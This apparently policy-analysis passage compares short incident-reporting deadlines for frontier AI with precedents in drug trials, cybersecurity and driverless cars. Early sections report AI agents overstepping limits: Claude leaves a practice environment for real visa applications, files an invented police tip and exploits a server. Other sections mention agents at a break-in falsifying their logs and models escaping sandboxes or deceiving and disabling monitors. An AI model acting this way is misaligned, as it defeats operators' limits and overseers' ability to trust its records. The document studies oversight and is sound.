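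The Force adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan gives no separate date for Michael's process, so this deadline is the best available guide to when the process should be ready. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, part of which will cover "model control and accountability".

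Michael will have to supply almost everything the October statement left out: a definition, a trigger, a recipient and some idea of what a report should contain. Without a new law, the resulting system will be voluntary.

### The voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the Force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. NIST had begun work on the subject before Anthropic's disclosures. In May, *AI Incident Management*, by NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026), outlined the problem, based on a White House plan to add AI to existing incident response procedures.

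The agencies use the term "super intelligence control incident" because Trump ordered them to stop using the words "artificial intelligence". The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits. Hoefer explains that these limits can be policies, controls or security measures.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. Claude's exploitation of the university server was arguably both. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident because the model was instructed to work in a practice environment but moved into a real one.

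The police tip is harder to classify because it isn't obvious which of Anthropic's controls Claude compromised. Anthropic had prohibited several actions, but not submitting forms. If it had prohibited that too, the tip would clearly have been a control incident. This is a weakness in the definition, because an operator that sets fewer limits for its agents will have fewer incidents under it.

The tip might instead count as a control near miss, the guidance's term for an event that stopped short of an incident but could foreseeably have led to one. A model that submits invented information to the police could foreseeably go on to break a rule its operator did set. The guidance sets up channels for companies to report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies, so a company unsure how to classify the event could report it either way.

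Under the guidance, developers should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. They should then find the root cause, write an incident report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These steps are much more demanding than the short statement that California and New York require.

Tamper-resistant logs would have been particularly useful after the Hugging Face break-in, where agents had falsified some of their records. They would have helped less in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had a record of what Claude had written, and could quote the tip word for word, but didn't find it until September. Developers need to review their logs regularly as well as protect them, and Casar's question about who was responsible for doing so applies here too.

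The practices and Michael's process will overlap only partly. If a hacker tricked a model into attacking somebody, the incident would belong in Michael's system, but the guidance wouldn't treat it as a control incident because an outsider directed the model. A developer could reasonably want a single form for both.

### The November recommendation on liability

The Force changed its approach at a White House meeting on 12 November, where officials recommended that, for at least the next 12 months, federal agencies limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents. The published accounts differ on which companies this would protect.

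*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes the liability protection as an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. An unnamed administration official told Bloomberg, where the story originated, that existing standards for regulatory action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives a different account, summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). In that account, the protection is for companies that are affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

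The think tank's account is probably closer to the recommendation, because it is more specific and its other details concern companies that defend themselves against attacks. The Force also called for fewer duplicate reporting requirements and for protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, from punitive action. Both would be odd in a measure aimed mainly at AI developers.

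The two accounts are also partly compatible. A recommendation that covers any company reporting a cybersecurity incident in good faith would protect both a hospital attacked by an AI agent and an AI developer whose model weights were stolen. The official may have emphasised the developers. But if a developer's own agent attacked someone else, Eastland's version would protect the developer, while the think tank's might protect only the victim. Both versions may exclude the false police tip, since it didn't involve a cyberattack.

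Protection is limited under either version because the Force can advise agencies but can't change the law, and its advice doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing. California's Attorney General could still pursue OpenAI, for example. The think tank's version also covers companies that report "voluntarily", but the Force insisted in October that reporting was not optional, so it isn't clear who would qualify.

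Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said that by the end of November the government would publish an overview of the laws that apply to American AI labs. Neither the overview nor the reporting process that Michael is designing had appeared by early December. For now, a developer that finds another false tip in its logs is under a White House instruction to disclose it immediately, but there is no enforceable federal deadline for doing so.

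## Short deadlines in drug trials, cybersecurity and driverless cars

Drug companies that run clinical trials in the United States have seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that their drug may have caused. This is the closest precedent for a seven-day AI deadline, and its record is mixed. When the regulator audited a sample of urgent reports from cancer trials, it found only 14% informative. Cybersecurity and driverless-car rules require a first report within one to five days, and their problems have also come more from what companies report than from how fast they report it.

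### Seven and fifteen days in drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets these deadlines in its rules on investigational new drugs, which are drugs that a company is testing on people before approval. The company or institution responsible for the trial is called the sponsor. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the government's online copy of the regulation, describes two kinds of urgent report:

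| | 7-day report | 15-day report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reactions | All serious and unexpected suspected reactions, worrying findings from other studies or from animal and laboratory tests, and a marked rise in a known serious reaction |
| Clock starts | When the sponsor first receives the information | When the sponsor determines that the information qualifies |
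| Goes to | The FDA | The FDA and all the doctors running trials of the drug for the sponsor |

Suppose a patient dies of liver failure and the sponsor hears about it on 2 March. If the death was unexpected and some evidence points to the drug, the report is due on 9 March. Suppose instead that the patient survives, with a liver injury that needs hospital treatment but isn't immediately dangerous. The sponsor studies the case for ten days and decides on 12 March that it qualifies, so under the regulation the report is due on 27 March. The FDA's summary for sponsors, *IND Application Reporting*, counts both periods from the day the sponsor first receives the information, which would make this report due on 17 March. The regulation is the binding text, but a cautious sponsor would follow the summary.

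A company can easily delay a deadline that runs from its own determination, as the SEC's does. The drug regulation partly makes up for this by requiring sponsors to promptly review and investigate safety information from any source, including foreign regulators and unpublished papers. The American AI laws and bills impose no such duty.

The regulation also covers findings that haven't harmed anybody. If a drug damages the organs of rats at doses close to those that patients will take, the sponsor has to report it within 15 days. This is the nearest thing in medicine to the Moran bill's duty to report a dangerous capability found in testing. But the FDA expects such a finding to change the trial, for example the dose or what patients must be told before they consent. The Moran bill doesn't tie a capability report to any change in what the developer does.

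*Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares five major drug regulators and finds that all of them give sponsors seven days to report fatal or life-threatening reactions and 15 days to report other serious ones. These deadlines are based on a shared international guideline.

### The causality test

People in a cancer trial are very ill, and many of them will die whatever the drug does. A sponsor therefore has to report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. The regulation gives three examples of such evidence:

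- a single case of something uncommon that is strongly associated with drugs, such as a severe skin reaction called Stevens-Johnson syndrome
- one or more cases of something that drugs don't usually cause but that is rare among the people taking this one, such as a ruptured tendon
- a comparison showing that an event happens more often to patients on the drug than to a control group

In a trial of 2,000 elderly people, half of them on a placebo, one broken hip is no evidence against the drug, because some of these people would have broken a hip anyway. But if 30 patients on the drug break a hip and only ten on the placebo do, the sponsor has evidence to report.

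An event is "unexpected" if the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, doesn't list it or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue starts to die, that event is unexpected.

### An audit of 160 reports

FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin tested how well expedited reporting works in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). The agency's cancer office had received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 48 a day. The officials picked 160 reports from 2015 at random and judged 22 informative. Given the sample size, the true share was probably between 9% and 20%.

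Mezher (2016) writes in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* that only 38 of the 160 reports met all three of the FDA's criteria. More than half of the 160 described events that the sponsor's own documents already listed. Sixteen of those 38 described events that the sponsor could have anticipated in the trial, leaving 22 that met the criteria and described events the sponsor could not have anticipated.

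Besides wasting time, the volume of these reports made valid safety signals "much more difficult to detect", as Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, told a conference in 2017 (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*). Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

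The FDA had already tried to cut uninformative reports by rewriting the definitions in 2010, but the number of reports per drug application seems to have risen slightly afterwards. The officials blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for when to report a pattern across many patients.

The length of the deadline isn't on that list. A short deadline probably doesn't help, though, because a sponsor that has a week to decide and worries about being sued will tend to file. The audit also measured only whether the reports were informative, not whether patients were better off because the FDA heard within seven days instead of 30.

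The FDA kept both deadlines but changed its guidance on what sponsors should report. A 2015 draft told sponsors to analyse serious events in aggregate, so that they would compare rates of events such as broken hips instead of reporting each one. That draft became part of a broader one in 2021, and the final version came out in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the final guidance repeats that an event must be serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug before the sponsor files, and gives companies more freedom over who reviews the combined data.

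Since 1 April 2026, the FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024) has also required commercial sponsors to send these reports as structured data instead of forms and narratives, so that reviewers can search and track them. It isn't clear yet whether any of these changes has raised the 14%. The FDA took ten years to turn its first draft on aggregate analysis into final guidance, which is a good argument for getting the definition right before an AI reporting law takes effect.

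### Drug sponsors and AI developers

An AI regulator should have far fewer reports to read, at least at first. If 15 developers each filed one a week, it would receive 780 a year, less than a twentieth of what the FDA's cancer office received. But the number of companies may be a poor guide to the number of reports. A developer can run more agents in an afternoon than a drug company has patients, and Anthropic's search of its own records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review. If a rule covered every attempt to get round a safeguard, a handful of developers could file as many reports as the drug rules produce.

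Cause is easier to establish for some AI incidents than for most drug reactions. If the logs record an agent breaking into a server, investigators don't need a control group to identify the cause. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is much more like the broken hip, because suicides also happen among people who have never used a chatbot and there is no placebo group. A single case will rarely settle what caused it. For deaths of this kind, a regular comparison of rates would probably be more useful to the EU's AI Office than the individual reports that the code of practice requires.

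The brochure is worth copying for frontier AI, where developers already publish system cards that describe how a new model behaved in tests. A law could excuse a developer from reporting behaviour that the card already describes, unless it turned out to be more serious than described. This would avoid a lot of repetition, but it would also tempt developers to list every bad behaviour they could think of, so the regulator would have to read the card critically when the model came out.

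The FDA's doctors and statisticians have usually reviewed the plan for a trial before the first patient takes the drug, so they have some idea what a seven-day report means. California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator have no comparable history with the models in the reports they will receive.

### Four deadlines in cybersecurity

Companies that suffer a hack can face several deadlines at once:

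| Rule | First report due | What starts the clock | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or the payment | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| SEC rule (US) | Four business days | The company determines that the incident is material | The public |
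| GDPR (EU) | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a personal data breach | The data protection authority |
| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours, with a fuller report at 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | The national authority or response team |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It covers organisations such as power companies and hospitals, but they don't have to report anything until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. In July 2026 it was aiming for September, after a lapse in its parent department's funding had delayed meetings with industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still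 there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA.

So we can't learn from CIRCIA whether a 72-hour deadline works, even though New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same window and a similar trigger. It is better evidence of what happens when Congress leaves the definitions to an agency. The Moran bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which developers it covers, while CISA has spent more than four and a half years on a comparable job.

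Much of the delay comes from the size of the task. The proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. In a 2024 analysis, CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, which would cost industry roughly $1.4 billion to write and the federal government roughly $1.2 billion to receive and use.

Companies told CISA that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the cancer-trial audit suggests the worry is reasonable. They also wanted the rule to fit with their existing reporting duties. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 agencies.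 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

In the meantime CISA has improved its form for voluntary reports. Since 9 November CISA has asked whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, to describe what the attacker did. This shared vocabulary lets CISA connect reports that would otherwise look unrelated. AI developers don't have an equally established vocabulary for what agents do, so if one company reports "sandbox escape" and another "unintended network access", an official has to work out whether they mean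 the same thing.

### Early filings under the SEC rule

The SEC's rule took effect in December 2023, and some of the first reports filed under it contained very little. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read the emails of some of its senior staff. It said the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it hadn't yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report a few days later. Both companies used the section of the form meant for material incidents, although neither had concluded that its incident was material.

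Companies' lawyers understandably do this, because a late filing can lead to a penalty and an unnecessary one usually doesn't. But investors couldn't tell which filings mattered. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings, asked companies to use that section only for incidents they had judged material and to report the others under a different heading. AI regulators could separate the two from the start, with one box on the form for "this meets the definition" and another for "we don't know yet".

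Attackers can also use public disclosure deadlines to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023, before the SEC's disclosure rule was in force, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. Someone who had stolen a model's weights could put pressure on a developer in the same way. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, because the thief can't see whether the developer has filed.

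### Over-reporting under GDPR

GDPR doesn't require companies to report data breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk, but many report them anyway. The UK's data protection regulator received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of the law, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 of them during the year, and about 82% of those required no action from the organisation. In September 2018 its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that around a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report.

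These numbers are weaker evidence of waste than the FDA's, because a regulator might want to know about a breach even if it may need no further action because the company has already dealt with it. But the European Commission evidently thinks the threshold for reporting is too low. In November 2025 it proposed limiting reports to breaches that pose a high risk to people and giving companies 96 hours instead of 72. The higher threshold would probably reduce the number of reports much more than the extra day would.

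If there were a phone line staffed by people who knew the subject, a developer unsure whether an agent's behaviour counts as a serious incident could settle the question in a ten-minute call. There are so few frontier developers that even a small office could offer this.

### Three stages under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services and other important companies, has the most carefully designed deadlines of the four:

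1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the company sends an early warning. It indicates whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the company sends a first assessment of how severe the incident is, with any technical signs of the attack that others could look for.
3. Within a month of the second report, the company sends a final report with the likely cause. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report and finishes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

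The authority should in turn answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on what to do. None of the American AI laws or bills provides for such a quick reply. A developer whose agents are running out of control on the internet might find a knowledgeable reply useful, and might report sooner if it expected one.

NIS2 treats an incident as significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption or loss, so a company can't wait for damage to occur before reporting. Under the directive, reporting doesn't in itself increase the company's liability. On paper, the directive addresses most of the objections to short deadlines for AI. There is little evidence yet of how it works in practice, because EU countries had until October 2024 to put it into national law and most of them were late.

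### Whether breach reporting reduces harm

The best evidence that mandatory reporting does any good comes from American data-breach laws. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. One possible reason is that companies took more care once they knew an official would hear about their failures. The study compares having to report with not having to, so it supports a reporting duty but not any particular deadline.

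Kesari also found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and that companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The AI laws' exemptions for testing deserve the same scrutiny.

A hacked company is usually a victim and can report without admitting to an attack, but an AI developer may have to report that its own agent was the attacker. The developer's lawyers will be more nervous about reporting than a hospital's would be after a ransomware attack, so good compliance with breach laws doesn't guarantee good compliance from AI developers. The main exception is stolen model weights, where the developer is the victim. Such thefts are familiar to any security team, and the cybersecurity deadlines apply with little change.

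### From one day to five for driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has instead lengthened a short deadline. In June 2021 it served an order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They had one day to report serious crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance, and had to file an update on the tenth day.

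The deadline ran from when a company had notice of a crash. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that information "from any source and in any form" counted as notice, even if nobody had verified it. If a robotaxi company read about a fatal crash on social media on Tuesday morning, its report was due on Wednesday.

The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the software caused the crash, either. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact and the crash, for example, killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. The company can check that from the car's data within an hour or so. The drawback is that it also has to report a crash in which a lorry hit a driverless car from behind at a red light.

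Carmakers objected to the deadline almost immediately. Auto Innovators (2021), their trade association, called it "overly stringent without any articulated rationale" and asked for a single report after five days, which would also make the tenth-day update unnecessary. Companies also complained about having to report minor incidents. Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, notes that a crash could be reportable because somebody towed the car, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how serious the crash was.

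NHTSA gave the industry much of this in 2025. Since 16 June that year, companies have had five calendar days to report the most serious crashes. This deadline replaced both the one-day report and the tenth-day update, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which towing was the only trigger. The official aim was to streamline reporting and focus on critical safety information, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) welcomed the programme's survival, since one of President Trump's transition teams had reportedly wanted to abolish it. It also criticised the new exemptions and the failure to deal with companies that underreport.

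The five-day deadline seems to me a reasonable trade-off. A crash is over in seconds, and NHTSA mostly uses the data to look for patterns and defects, so it doesn't need to hear about each crash by the next morning. Ballard Spahr reports that the data led to several voluntary recalls of driverless systems. An AI agent that has escaped may still be active on the second day, or the tenth, so the case for a very short first deadline is stronger for AI than it was for cars.

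The best-known failure under the one-day rule was a report that arrived on time but was incomplete. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports, although some employees already knew about it when the first was filed. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA could establish the omission because there was video and an injured person. A regulator would have a much harder time discovering that a developer had left the worst part out of a report on an incident inside its own network.

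Manufacturers whose cars automatically send back data learn about more crashes, so they file more reports under the order than manufacturers whose cars don't. NHTSA warns people who use the crash reports about this. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring, and AI laws will have the same problem.

Copying the 30-second test would be harder, but something like it might work. A law could require a report whenever an agent's traffic leaves a test network that was supposed to be closed, whatever the agent was trying to do. The developer could check this in its network records, without a debate about intent or catastrophic risk. The rule would catch some harmless mistakes, like the car at the red light. Ballard Spahr also mentions a dispute over whether recall rules apply to prototypes that a manufacturer is still testing, which closely resembles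 Europe's argument about unreleased models.

### Near misses and voluntary reports

All these rules apply mainly to events that have already done damage or clearly could. Wei and Heim found this to be typical of the nine American industries they studied, including nuclear power, dams, railways and healthcare. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and voluntary systems cover much of the rest.

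In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only after an injury will leave most of the useful warnings unreported.

Aviation shows how well voluntary reporting can work. Its main confidential system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied this design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it wasn't working.

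AI looks more like the railways in this respect. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and that the industry has almost no labour unions to help run a reporting scheme, as unions do in aviation. These are good reasons to make reporting mandatory for at least the serious near misses.

When NHTSA's older requirements didn't make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or answered in confusing language. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. The crash order leaves much less room for this because it uses specific criteria, such as the 30-second window and airbag deployment.

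A reporting duty can reduce the amount of information that exists, because firms that expect a report to turn up in a lawsuit may deliberately record less. An AI developer, for example, might keep agents' logs for a week instead of a year. It might still file its first report on day seven, but the logs would be gone by the time the regulator asked follow-up questions. This is another reason to adopt the duty to preserve data that GovAI recommends.

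## How the rules compare and why days rather than months

The table covers four laws and two bills. It leaves out the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 and the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026; the Code is voluntary | In House committee | In House committee |
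| Who reports | Developers training past 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 | Developers the Secretary of Commerce designates | Developers training past 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
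| Ordinary window | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | Up to 7 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency window | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None | "Expedited", with no number | 24 hours |
| Harm required? | Yes, except for some deception | Same | Same | Yes in the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No | Not for stolen weights, loss of control or some deception |
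| Testing | Exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it | Same | Same | May exclude unreleased models | Exempts some elicited behaviour, on four conditions | Same as California |
| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only as background in a final report | Covered if only luck or outsiders prevented serious harm | No separate category |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce; law enforcement in emergencies |
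| Maximum penalty | $1 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation, counted daily |

In every column, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of these rules limits how long a company takes to notice one. The rules differ most on whether harm must already have occurred. Under the state laws and the EU's Act, developers mostly report after someone or something has been harmed, while the two bills cover many events that have hurt nobody.

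All six also set the first deadline in days. The three states and the FRONTIER Act already have large developers send the government a summary of risks from internal use about every three months. Legislators could have let developers report incidents in the next summary, which would mean an average delay of about 45 days. Anyone arguing for a deadline in days has to show what harm that delay would cause.

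### Warning others while the danger lasts

Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment through a flaw in a popular program for controlling network traffic. Other developers that use the program in their own tests remain exposed to the same flaw until somebody tells them about it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that developers who hear about one another's risks can improve their own safety practices. They propose that developers share information about incidents and near misses with governments, other developers and outside experts, but share details of how they train their models only with governments. They don't propose a deadline, but a warning about the flaw would be far more useful on day 3 than on day 45.

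However, the recipient may not pass the warning on. The state laws list only government bodies as permitted recipients of copies of a report, and the FRONTIER Act would have Commerce restrict reports to staff who need them. Other developers can count on an anonymised annual summary at most, and the first is due on 1 January 2029 under the Illinois General Assembly's text. A developer could report an escape within 72 hours in January 2027, and its competitors might not read about it until two years later.

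An office could still publish a warning about the network program without naming the developer, but only once it knows about the flaw. So the argument for speed still holds, but it depends on the office issuing a warning, which none of the American texts requires. The Moran bill comes closest, since it allows Commerce to use a report to prevent or mitigate a risk to public safety.

Developers can also warn one another without a government. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum credits the arrangement with concrete safety improvements. The six listed participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face and xAI are not among them. Kolt and colleagues' proposal has a similar gap, because only developers that contribute information would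 receive any. That condition is a sensible way to stop free-riding on research, but a bad rule for urgent warnings, because it would put a company's users in more danger if the company refused to join.

### Evidence that disappears

According to act legal's summary of the European Commission's reasoning, the information that might explain an incident is often "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of it. Suppose a developer deletes its agents' logs after 30 days. An agent breaks into a server on 1 March, and the developer recognises the incident on 20 March. A seven-day report arrives on 27 March, which gives an official four days to ask for the logs before the developer deletes them on 31 March, whereas a 15-day report arrives on 4 April, after the deletion.

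One objection is that a law could simply make companies keep the logs. The Commission reached much the same conclusion, and wants providers to track relevant information before any serious incident occurs. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that developers should have to preserve logs and agents' traces from incidents in internal training and testing.

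A duty to preserve records protects them better than a short deadline does, because it can cover records made before anyone noticed a problem. But the incident-reporting provisions of the five American texts don't include such a duty. Until they do, an early report at least gives an official the chance to ask for records to be kept.

Preserving logs also does not preserve people's memories. An engineer who dismissed an alert can probably explain the decision a few days later. After three months of internal meetings, the engineer may remember the company's explanation better than the original reason.

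### Time to shape the account or ship the product

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous capability or a security flaw in its model would tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or "quietly patch it up before release". They proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, but the last possibility is also a reason for a short mandatory deadline, because a long one gives the laboratory more time to patch the problem quietly.

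A 15-day deadline gives a company time to release a model before reporting an incident involving it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 10 June and discovers on 1 June that the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. A 72-hour report is due on 4 June and a seven-day report on 8 June. A 15-day report isn't due until 16 June, six days after the release.

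An early report wouldn't necessarily stop the release. Among the American texts, only the FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend a model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Commerce would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could then issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90. In New York, the developer could report on 4 June and still release the model on 10 June. But releasing a model days after telling a regulator that the model deceived its monitors would look terrible if anything went wrong later, which might make some companies wait.

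A short deadline is less useful against a company that wants to shape its account of an incident. Cruise left the worst fact about its robotaxi crash out of a report due within one day. An early report does give officials a fixed version of events to compare with later ones, and this works best if companies are penalized for misleading reports. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's similar ban covers only the reports that developers publish when they release models. General federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements to a federal agency, but the bill's ban should cover incident reports too.

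### Models that change within weeks

A report that arrives after three months may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Kolt and colleagues note that the risks of frontier systems change continually because their capabilities are hard to predict. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives the example of OpenAI, which rated the cyber and weapons risks of its leading model as low in summer 2024 and those of a successor as medium by that winter.

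This example shows change over months, so it supports a deadline of a few weeks at least as well as one of seven days. Many lessons also remain useful after the model is replaced. If a method of confining agents fails with this year's model, it will probably fail with next year's too.

The argument is stronger when it concerns behaviour rather than capability. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that today's models often misbehave openly, and that developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, which tends to leave misbehaviour that is harder to detect. A developer that catches its model switching off monitors may well retrain it within days. By the next quarterly summary, nobody outside the company could examine the original, and the new version might only have learned to hide the behaviour. An early report lets an outside expert ask to examine the original before it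 is replaced. A duty to keep a copy would be more reliable, but somebody would still have to know that the copy was worth examining.

Reports also need to identify the version involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, one model can have many versions with different tools and safeguards. The Code requires signatories to identify the model in their first report, while the state laws require only a short description and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use. If a developer runs five versions of a model, a California official might not learn from the report which one is dangerous.

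### Lead time for governments

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes the shortest deadline. A developer would have to tell the government about an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The proposal draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega argues that speed matters because an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down an electricity grid within hours. According to PYMNTS, Rep. Moran made a related but milder argument, describing the seven-day bill as an early-warning mechanism.

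A fast report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving Commerce no power to demand documents about an incident and for not obliging the Secretary to act on a report. Only the independent verifiers, which oversee about five of the largest companies, would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The Moran bill has the opposite gap, since it provides subpoena power but no power to stop a model.

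California and New York also give different reasons for timely reporting. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, includes a finding that reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The New York State Senate's version of this sentence leaves out assessing and responding. New York therefore has a much shorter deadline than California but a more modest stated purpose.

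The first recipient of a report doesn't have to do everything. If a developer reports that its agent is inside a power company's network, an official can call the power company and the FBI without any special authority over AI. To do more than that, according to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority with enough resources to use it, and independence. A 24-hour deadline makes sense for an agency that has these things, or for an office with someone on duty who can quickly reach such an agency.

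Ortega's proposal also has a gap, because it covers only models that the public can use, and the most serious incidents of 2026 began in internal tests. Ortega acknowledges that the same approach could extend to internal use, and after the Hugging Face break-in it clearly should.

### When the early facts are wrong

Allowing incomplete first reports answers much of the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about short deadlines, but it doesn't deal with reports that turn out to be false. How much false reports matter depends on what officials do with them.

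Suppose a developer reports that an agent may have copied passwords from a cloud company. Asking the company's customers to change their passwords would cost them $2 million in total and prevent a $50 million loss if the report is right, so it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 4% chance of being right. If officials instead shut down a model at a cost of $40 million to prevent the same loss, they should be at least 80% confident that the report is right.

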